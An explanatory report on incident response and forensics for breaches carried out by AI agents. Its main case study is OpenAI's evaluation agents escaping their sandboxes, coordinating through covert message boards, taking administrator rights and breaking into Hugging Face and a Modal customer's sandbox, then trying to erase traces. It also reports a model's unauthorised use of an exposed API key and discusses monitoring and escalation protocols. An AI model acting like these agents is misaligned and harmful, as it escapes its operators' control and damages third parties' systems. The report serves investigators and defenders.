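# Responding to AI-involved breaches: the expertise required and the forensic evidence available

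## Security incidents, AI safety incidents and who responds to them

An AI-involved breach is unauthorised access to a computer system in which an AI system carried out a substantial part of the intrusion. The AI system is usually an agent, meaning a model that is connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and takes many steps towards a goal on its own. The organisation or person running the agent is its operator. An agent may break in because a person ordered it to, or without its operator intending it.

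AI-involved breaches fall within the work of two groups of specialists. Incident responders detect intrusions, stop them and work out what happened. Alignment researchers study whether AI systems pursue what their developers intend, and they normally work on models under test. A public case in July 2026 involved both kinds of work. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let three researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate at its headquarters.

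### The stages of incident response

Most descriptions of incident response start from a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in 2004. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition, SP 800-61 revision 3. Its definition of an incident, taken from federal law, covers any occurrence that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, as well as violations of security and acceptable-use policies. Every example it lists involves an attacker, but the definition does not require one, so an AI agent that breaks its operator's usage rules can meet it without a human intruder.

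The 2012 edition described a loop of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Incidents were fairly rare then, and teams usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues replaced the loop with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the ongoing work of setting policy, knowing the risks and maintaining safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response. In this model, teams apply lessons to all six functions as soon as they learn them.

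Detection begins with telemetry, the records that systems produce automatically about network traffic, logins and running processes. Software filters these records, analysts review what remains, and the organisation declares an incident when the facts meet criteria it set in advance. Reports can also come from outside the organisation. Nelson and colleagues mention a call from a stranger who claims that one of the organisation's systems is attacking theirs, and an operator might well learn this way that its agent is misbehaving.

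Responders next triage incidents, ranking them by factors such as the importance of the affected system and how far the attack has gone, rather than simply by order of arrival. Analysis establishes the sequence of events and the root cause. Containment stops the intrusion from continuing or spreading, eradication removes what the intruder left behind and closes the way in, and recovery restores clean systems and checks that they work. Meanwhile, the organisation notifies customers, regulators or the police as the law requires.

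The steps overlap and can conflict. A post on Microsoft's security blog advises responders to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel. Leaving an intruder active can yield more evidence, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder may use the delay to compromise more systems. Delay is riskier when AI agents are involved. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. They also discussed why isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Revoking the agent's credentials may matter more than isolating the machine.

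Nelson and colleagues list managers, incident handlers, engineers, lawyers, press officers, human resources staff, building security and the owners of the affected systems among those who respond to incidents. Handlers may be employees, contractors or people on call from elsewhere. The list includes no specialist in the behaviour of AI models, but the roles are only examples.

### What digital forensics adds

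A team can contain an intrusion without proving what happened. Proving it requires digital forensics, which is the collection, preservation and analysis of computer records so that others can check conclusions about past events. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) divides the process into collection, examination, analysis and reporting.

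Preservation comes first because data in a running computer's memory vanishes at shutdown and new entries overwrite old logs. Kent and colleagues advise analysts to rank sources by likely value, by how soon the data will be lost and by the effort of getting it. After copying, the analyst computes a message digest, a short string derived from the whole content, for both the original and the copy. Matching digests show that the copy is faithful. A chain of custody, which is a log of everyone who held the evidence and what they did with it, guards against claims of tampering. For AI cases, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices in October 2026 that also call for operators to keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the environments in which agents ran, as far as an investigation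 needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The analyst builds a timeline from the preserved records by lining up entries from several machines, whose clocks may disagree. The analyst also has to determine the scope of the incident, meaning everything the intruder touched. To do this, responders search systems beyond the known targets for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as an address or a file's fingerprint. Nelson and colleagues caution that a superficial search can leave the incident running unnoticed elsewhere.

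Attribution, or working out who did it, is often the hardest part. A login record ties an action to an account, but anyone with the password could have used that account. When an agent is involved, investigators have to trace the action further, from the account to a particular run of the agent, then to the model and its operator, and perhaps to a person who gave the order.

Kent and colleagues also prefer that an independent third party do the forensic work when an incident may involve a member of the response team. An operator that investigates its own agent has a similar conflict of interest, since the findings may embarrass it. *How Security Incidents Are Different ... and How They're Exactly the Same* (de Vesine and Randazzo, 2026) identifies lawyers' rules about what responders must and must not document as a main difference between security incidents and ordinary outages.

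### What alignment researchers do

*The Factory Gate Fallacy*, an essay on AI safety skills in organisations, describes alignment and interpretability as the study of "what the model is and what it is trying to do". Interpretability examines a model's internal workings. Much of this research has no bearing on a break-in, but three of its methods are relevant.

Researchers read transcripts to find the point at which an agent left its task and the reasons the model wrote down at that point. A transcript is the record of one agent's run: its instructions, its tool calls, the results and, if the operator kept it, the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. When there are too many transcripts for people to read, researchers use other models to help. This carries a risk. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis in the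 Hugging Face investigation was "very credulous" towards the agents' reasoning.

Researchers can also rebuild the situation and rerun the model with one feature changed (say, whether the instructions describe the target as real or simulated), then compare how often the conduct recurs. Conventional responders replay faults too, but Microsoft points out that the same prompt may give a different output tomorrow, so one rerun proves little. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. If every run carried that chance, the probability of seeing the conduct at least once in n reruns would be 1 − (1 − 0.082)^n, and an investigator would need 36 reruns to push it past 95%. Even then, the reruns would show only what the model tends to do in such a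 situation, and the investigator would need the original records to establish what it did during the incident.

The last of the three is tracing behaviour back to training. Developers train models partly by reinforcing outputs that score well, so a researcher can look for training tasks that rewarded similar conduct, or test earlier saved versions of the model to see when the conduct first appeared. This requires access to the model and its training records, which normally only the developer has. Microsoft's post warns that training data, later adjustments and the user's input can together cause problem behaviour, and that an investigation may narrow the factors without isolating one defect.

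Responders and alignment researchers can mean different things when they ask why a breach happened. A responder may identify the root cause as an account with too many permissions, while an alignment researcher wants to know why the model used them. They also use different vocabularies. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a consultant describes working as a translator between people who talk about alignment and control and people who talk about compliance, threat models and risk registers.

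### Three kinds of case

When a person uses AI to break into a system, the intent is the person's, and the AI agent does work that a hacker would otherwise do by hand. As in any intrusion, investigators want to know who the person was and what they took. They also want to know how much of the work the AI did.

An agent can also break into a system without its operator intending it to. The October 2026 practices define a closely related event, the "control incident", in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies contrast this with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where a computer system is the target, because in a control incident the AI system is the source. (The agencies write "super intelligence" for AI because of a recent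 executive order.) Control incidents also include events other than breaches, such as unauthorised payments.

Such a breach is not always a misalignment incident, in which an AI system knowingly acts against the intentions or limits of its developer or user. Anthropic disclosed cases in which its test machines had a live internet connection while the models' instructions described an offline simulation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security vendor's co-founder. The access was still unauthorised, but it is difficult to determine whether a model in that position acted knowingly.

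Finally, someone can attack an AI system itself, for instance by prompt injection, which is planting instructions in text that the agent will read. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. The term AI-involved breach covers break-ins by people using AI and by agents acting outside their operator's intent. It does not cover attacks on AI systems, which are useful mainly for comparison because investigators need many of the same records.

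The categories can overlap. If an outsider plants text that makes a company's agent break into a third party's network, the outsider has both attacked an AI system and used it to attack someone else. The US agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not count the event as a control incident. It belongs with break-ins by people using AI, even though the agent was not the attacker's.

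These labels are still unsettled, though the choice between them can determine which team hears about an event. Gartner analyst Craig Porter complains in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* that organisations have no shared definition of an AI incident. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 again, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

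### An invented example

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that answers customer complaints. One night its task is to draft a reply to a complaint about a late parcel. The agent holds a valid credential for a service account that can read both the order table and the full customer database. At 02:14 the agent reads all 40,000 customer records. The account permits this query, but nobody asked for it and it falls outside the agent's task.

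| Question | Database access log | Agent's transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What left the database, and when? | 40,000 rows at 02:14 | The same query and its result, if the operator kept tool results |
| Who or what sent the query? | A service account and a network address | This run of the agent |
| What was the task? | Nothing | The complaint and the operator's instructions |
| Why the whole database? | Nothing | A stated reason, at most |
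| Does a further copy exist? | Nothing | Only copies that the agent made through logged tools |
| Would the agent do it again? | Nothing | Nothing |

The log is valuable because it was written by the database rather than the agent. TechRadar's contributor advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and the receiving system's log as independent evidence. But the log entry would look the same if an employee had ordered the agent to copy the records, if the complaint had contained planted instructions, or if a thief had used the credential from the same machine. An investigator needs the transcript to tell these cases apart. Suppose the transcript contains the complaint, with no planted text, followed by the agent's reasoning that the order number matches nothing, so the customer list may help to find the right person. If the query and the time also match the log, the retailer can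 be fairly confident that its agent read the database in an attempt to finish the job.

Neither record is enough to establish whether that reasoning produced the query, or whether anything in the model marked the records as off limits. AISI had the same difficulty after its own tests. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* notes that AISI could not yet establish when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

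A responder would revoke the credential, look for copies and cut the account's permissions, which would end the exposure whatever caused the model's behavior. To find the cause, an alignment researcher might rerun the complaint 200 times with the faulty order number and 200 times with a correct one. If the agent read the whole database in 34 of the runs with the faulty number and in one of the others, the faulty number would look like the trigger. The retailer may not need to know that, but a company that runs the same model in a thousand places with other permissions probably does.

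The first question is whether responding to an AI-involved breach requires a skill that neither ordinary responders nor alignment researchers have, or whether it is enough for the two groups to work together. The second is what forensic evidence the public has on such breaches, who produced it, and why so little of it comes from third-party investigators, meaning people employed by neither the operator nor the affected organisation. The retailer had both the agent's transcript and the access log. When an agent enters another organisation's systems, the operator has the transcript, the affected organisation has the access log, and a third-party investigator starts without either.

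## How early warnings were handled before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had the logs of the machines the agents had entered. For several days, neither company knew that their records covered the same event. People at OpenAI had seen the agents' conduct three times before the breach, and each time the work that produced it continued or soon resumed.

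Most of what the public knows about those warnings comes from OpenAI's account of its own decisions, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and let METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI limited that study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later, according to METR (2026). The earliest warning fell outside that period, and the researchers had little material on the other two.

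The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, each of which requires the model to exploit flawed software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI switched off the filters that restrict its public models to measure the most the models could do. It kept the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. The sandboxes could still reach Artifactory, an internal store from which agents fetched software packages, and many agents shared one login to it. Agents in training runs used the same kind of store. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

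| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did | Days from the start of the breach (11 July) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Not stated | 46 before |
| 27 June | A scan of the research network, traced to an ExploitGym run | Advised that the run need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | Intruders with administrator rights in Artifactory | Rebuilt Artifactory; evaluations resumed on 7 July | 6 before |
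| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a breach | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected | 6 after |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by Artifactory accounts | Began stopping ExploitGym runs | 8 after |
| 20 July | The same traces in both companies' records | Told Hugging Face | 9 after |

### Late May: a team sees the message board

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in Artifactory, a package store, asking other agents to upload the file. Others found such notes the next day and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages through the store. By 26 May agents had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet.

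Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also observed forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whether it told anyone else, so readers cannot know whether the team kept the warning to itself or passed it to someone who thought it minor.

An ordinary security engineer could have seen that a sandbox without internet access has failed if a program inside it reaches the internet, whatever the program was trying to do. An alignment researcher would also have been concerned because this was happening during training, which could reinforce the behaviour. The model behind most of the later intrusion trained while the board and the internet route were open. When OpenAI reviewed the model's reasoning, it found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply over one training run. Closing the channel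 in May might have produced a less troublesome model, though nobody can check this now.

### 27 June: responders find the cause and let the run continue

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines on a network to see which services answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

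OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Its report describes the alert in the body but omits it from the closing list of key events. The reason may be that ExploitGym requires models to hack, so scanning a network could have looked like part of the test. Someone who knew how the test worked could have explained that the agents had no legitimate reason to look beyond their own targets or talk to agents on other tasks.

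The responders also missed two new administrator accounts in Artifactory, which they could have found without any knowledge of AI. Agents obtained administrator rights there at 20:15 UTC on 26 June and created the accounts within 22 minutes. A routine check of the incident's scope on 27 June, including Artifactory's list of accounts, should have turned them up. OpenAI does not say whether anyone looked. Its responders reported an unauthorised account eight days later, after the system had crashed.

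### 5 July: a rebuild that lasted two days

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory brought it down late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an account, repositories and plugins that nobody had authorised, which together indicated an administrator-level compromise. They took the system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they blocked the flaw the agents had used, brought a rebuilt Artifactory online and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

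This was competent incident response by the usual standards, but it did not keep the agents off the public internet. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt system came online, agents had regained access, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the old board or understand the significance of the communication between agents. Yet responders had linked an evaluation to the board eight days earlier, and an internal team had seen it about 40 days earlier. OpenAI does not say whether any of those people worked on the July incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a post published alongside the report, adds that the rebuild wiped the board as a side effect.

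Rebuilding a system works against a human intruder because it removes the accounts and programs the intruder left behind, but OpenAI was about to launch more agents on the same kind of task. There were 198 tasks among the 898 in ExploitGym that none of its models had solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI worked this out only afterwards. An alignment researcher who had seen persistent models attempt impossible tasks might have predicted that the next agents would look for another way out.

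OpenAI could have stopped the agents without understanding them. On 20 July it first denied its research sandboxes all outbound network access, then removed Artifactory from that environment. Had it done so on 5 July, the agents would have lost their way out. An alignment researcher could have given OpenAI a reason to take such a drastic step even though it interrupts a lot of legitimate research.

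Security practitioners have tended to blame the response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to missed warning signs and gaps in monitoring and governance. That explanation fits 27 June well, when the responders had most of the facts and could have found the rest with ordinary methods. It fits 5 July less well, because a responder could have followed every standard procedure and still not expected the next batch of agents to break out again.

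### How the two companies matched their cases

Agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 13 July they had taken credentials and private code and gained administrator-level access to parts of its production systems. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer that might have lost data. The report contains no sign that anyone at OpenAI had yet asked whether the attack came from its own network. OpenAI could have checked by searching its outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face.

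OpenAI eventually found out about the breach through a separate intrusion into its own research infrastructure. Its agents were attacking that infrastructure by 19 July, and at 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. This activity had not contributed to the Hugging Face breach, and the alert would not have gone off if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July.

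The match then took about a day:

1. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's security staff examined a file that an earlier ExploitGym run had left on a public storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single account where the agents had been keeping attack tools and stolen credentials.
2. Among the files preserved from that account, responders found credentials for Hugging Face. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.
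3. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with its own breach.
4. It also reported that the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory system and the same storage account had turned up in its own forensic work.

The shared credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials from public pages where another intruder could have found them. OpenAI concluded from the overlap only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The network name was stronger evidence because it pointed to a system that OpenAI ran. The storage account connected the attack on Hugging Face to a place where OpenAI's agents had kept their tools.

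These were all conventional indicators of compromise. To compare them, the two companies had to talk to each other, but they did not need to know how the agents reasoned. They were already in contact on 17 July, so they could perhaps have made the match sooner, but OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the network name. OpenAI told the public of its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the breach began.

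### OpenAI's new rules for escalation

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It attributes part of the difficulty to behaviour that does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and says that recognising such behaviour can require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of a model's training). It is adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing incident response plan, with these main parts:

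- **Severity triggers.** A framework will list the kinds of conduct that staff must escalate and the response to each level of severity. Examples include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past a third party's security controls.
- **Named response teams.** OpenAI will specify which teams must take part in a misalignment response, including security and safety staff.
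- **Decision rights.** The protocol will settle who decides to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.
- **The 30-minute rule.** When a severe alert pages the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The protocol's trigger for unauthorised coordination would have covered what the internal team saw in late May. Clear decision rights would have mattered on 7 July, when evaluations restarted. OpenAI's report does not identify who approved the restart. Much of the protocol is still a plan, and the report does not include the severity levels or name the roles that will hold the decision rights.

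The 30-minute rule is the most concrete change because it reverses the default. A run now stops unless staff can show that nothing is wrong, whereas on 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The responders that day had confirmed that the port sweep was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the evaluation if the alert counted as severe and the rule covers alerts from network tools. That coverage is unclear, since OpenAI describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring agents' reasoning. Even then, a pause might only have delayed the breach. OpenAI interrupted its evaluations after the much more alarming discovery of 5 July, but restarted them two days later.

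The rule would have made a clearer difference on 19 July. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Before then, an agent had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them. The timeline lists this at 14:43, about two hours after a 30-minute deadline would have expired.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

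OpenAI is also expanding its chain-of-thought monitoring, which uses automated systems to check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. Before the breach, it focused this monitoring on its internal coding agents and paid less attention to research runs. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. It claims that if the current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

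The dates make it believable that a page could have gone out "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach. To give a full day's warning, it would have had to go out by 04:38 UTC on 10 July. By then agents had been on the internet for two days, rebuilt their message board and broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, so a monitor would have had plenty to detect. But the Modal break-in began at 08:30 on 9 July, some 44 hours before the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face, so the page could still have come too late for Modal's customer.

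The claim is much weaker evidence of how the monitoring will perform next time. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved in this incident, so they should be good at spotting the same incident again. OpenAI also does not say which event would have triggered the page, or how often the system raises a severe alert over a harmless run.

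False alarms matter a great deal when every page starts a 30-minute clock. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs after the breach. If its monitors wrongly raised a severe alert in one run out of 10,000, a million runs would produce 100 false pages, and staff who receive that many may start dismissing them too quickly. A fairer test would mix harmless runs with recordings of other incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen, and have an outsider count both the misses and the false alarms.

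The agents also made monitoring easier by writing openly about what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized". A model that wrote less about its plans would be harder to catch this way, though its actions would still leave traces.

OpenAI's history also gives reason to doubt that an earlier alert would have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Better monitoring helps with the missed signs. But on 27 June an alert did arrive, and responders traced it to the right evaluation within two weeks of the breach, so an earlier warning would have helped only if someone had been willing to stop the run.

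### The wiki incident and the misalignment label

None of these rules can work until somebody decides that an event calls for incident response. In September 2026, a public dispute arose over that decision in the case of agents that had been writing to a German website.

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki, a wiki for programmers, into a message board. They found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Agents began posting there on 24 May, made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and stopped on 22 June except for a last burst of posts on 1 and 2 July (Willison, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*,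 2026). The researchers believe that these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because the wiki agents had permission to use the web and did not have to escape from a sandbox (Fortune, 2026).

In a statement of 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident an instance of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed. It said it had historically treated misalignment as mainly a research question, to be covered in publications such as system cards, which describe a model's testing and risks. For the Hugging Face breach, where misalignment had harmed the security of OpenAI and others, the company said it followed a "traditional security incident response playbook".

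OpenAI handled the two incidents very differently. It began working with Hugging Face as soon as it made the connection, and informed the public the next day. It made no separate announcement about the wiki episode, which the public learned of from outsiders 74 days after the main burst of activity ended. The statement does not mention any contact with the people who run the wiki, one of whom had been deleting the agents' pages by hand.

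The label may not fully explain the silence. A Reuters story, carried as NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, cites unnamed people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Other unnamed sources said that investigators who wanted a wider inquiry met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited. Without internal records, outsiders cannot tell how much of the silence was due to the label and how much to embarrassment.

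The label itself is defensible. DseWiki lets anyone edit its pages, so most of the posts may have involved no unauthorised access, in which case they would not make the episode an AI-involved breach. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputes this. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode does not fit neatly into the European Union's reporting categories.

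An event that falls short of a breach can still be useful to responders. On the wiki, agents were exchanging ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The main burst of posts ended five days before the alert of 27 June, and a responder who knew about it would have had good reason to take another message board seriously. It is not clear whether OpenAI knew by then. Willison presumes that the posts stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down, but that is a guess, and the run may have finished on its own.

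OpenAI published a disclosure framework and six reports of misbehaviour on 16 September. It acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. Such a process could give a team like the one in late May somewhere to report what it had seen.

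One of the six reports describes agents using an internal software repository as a message board to ask for missing files, much as they had in May. In another case, while answering a routine question about earnings in a California county, a model found an exposed API key, a credential for a software service, and used it without authorisation. Many security teams would log that as unauthorised access, but OpenAI disclosed it as misalignment. Classifying such events as misalignment therefore no longer keeps them out of public view, although OpenAI still chooses which ones to publish. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

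## Reconstructing an AI agent's intrusion from system records

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it had neither the operator's transcripts nor access to the models, but it had already put thousands of the intruder's actions in order. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) offers a way to work out what an investigator in that position can establish. Its process model starts with what the investigator can access, because this limits what they can collect, preserve, analyse and report.

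### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights, earlier saved versions (checkpoints), training data and training settings. Usually only the developer has this access. Grey-box access covers everything around the model, such as prompts, logs, records of tool calls and configuration, but not the weights or training data. A company that runs another company's model typically has grey-box access. An investigator with black-box access sees only inputs, outputs, timing and other outward behaviour, and depends on the model's holder for anything more. Regulators and outside response teams tend to start with black-box access. Real cases fit these categories less neatly, and an investigator may have the logs but not the prompts.

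Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial advice firm. The firm's assistant runs on another company's model, searches a store of documents before it answers, and can execute transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the store, planted instructions, a model update or a weakness in the checks.

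Three parties investigate:

- **The model's provider** has white-box access. It preserves the weights and the data used for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. It then estimates which training examples influenced the behaviour and traces it to poisoned ones. The paper rates this finding as high confidence.
- **The firm** has grey-box access. It freezes the document store and exports its logs. It finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured. This is a medium-confidence finding.
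- **The regulator** has black-box access. It builds a surrogate, a stand-in model that imitates the assistant, and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic. It cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what the model was reading, so its conclusion is low confidence.

The regulator also learns that the provider has since updated the model, so it cannot test the version that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, configuration and documents that produced it. Without it, an outsider has to assume that the model they are examining is the one that caused the harm.

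The confidence ratings illustrate the model but don't test it, because the paper stipulates what each party would find. The "high" rating looks generous, since the paper warns elsewhere that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. In a real dispute, the provider would also have an interest in the answer.

### The order in which evidence disappears

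Traditional forensics has an order of volatility, which ranks evidence by how soon it will vanish. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems.

| Evidence, most volatile first | When an investigator can recover it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Memory of the AI chips during a run | Rarely, and only with recording tools already in place |
| 2. The full text presented to the model | If the operator logged or intercepted it |
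| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | If someone was capturing them at the time |
| 4. Working memory of the server running the agent | In principle, though current tools interpret it poorly |
| 5. Logs of requests and responses | If logging was on |
| 6. The document store that the model searches | Usually, but its contents keep changing |
| 7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its memory | If the agent's software keeps them |
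| 8. Weights and checkpoints | Easily, for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and history | Only with the developer's help, in most cases |

An outside investigator who arrives late is likely to miss the evidence at both ends of the list. The evidence at the top is gone unless somebody arranged in advance to record it, and the developer holds the evidence at the bottom, which is often the best for explaining a cause.

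Dehghantanha and Homayoun's rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, however valuable the durable evidence might be. In the older NIST guide, Kent and colleagues also weigh likely value and effort, which seems more sensible for a small team. A team that spends its first hour on chip memory it can barely interpret might lose a log that is about to be overwritten. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold and have not tested it on a body of real investigations.

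### Where Hugging Face's records came from

Hugging Face followed its disclosure with a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The company grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters.

The key records came from a sandbox that Hugging Face did not own. The agents had taken it over and were running their campaign from it. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while working to stop the intrusion, according to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* identifies the sandbox as a coding environment that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and says the agents did not compromise Modal's own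 infrastructure.

These logs recorded the agents' side of the intrusion. Investigators mapped the entries to shell commands, which are typed instructions to an operating system, and to answers the agents had submitted to OpenAI's evaluation. They then looked for corresponding traces in Hugging Face's own records, including logs from the machines that process datasets, the interface through which programs use the site, and the software container where the agents had gained a foothold.

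Matching the sandbox's records against Hugging Face's logs matters because the agents had administrator rights on the sandbox and could have changed or deleted what it recorded. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a separate investigation using public data, reports that agents did try to remove traces of their work. Hugging Face's logs were also at some risk because the agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems. But to hide an action completely, the agents would have had to remove it from both sets of records.

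The Hugging Face case only partly fits the process model. Hugging Face had never used the models that attacked it, so it started with even less than the regulator in the example, who at least had the assistant's outputs. It then recovered the sandbox logs, which gave it records of the agents' actions that would normally require grey-box access. With these, it could reconstruct quite well what the agents had done in its systems without access to the models. The low confidence that Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign to black-box findings applies mainly to why an AI system behaved as it did. Records from the affected systems can provide strong evidence of what it did.

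### What the numbers cover

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the incident, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks this down by day: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The average over nearly 108 hours was roughly 160 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The rate was twice as high on 11 July, the busiest day.

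Some of these actions took place outside Hugging Face. In extracts collected in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says the agents were inside its infrastructure for about two and a half days. The agents had taken at least 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, before they first extracted secrets from one of its machines early on 11 July. Hugging Face's logs may contain few records to compare with the sandbox's logs for much of that early activity.

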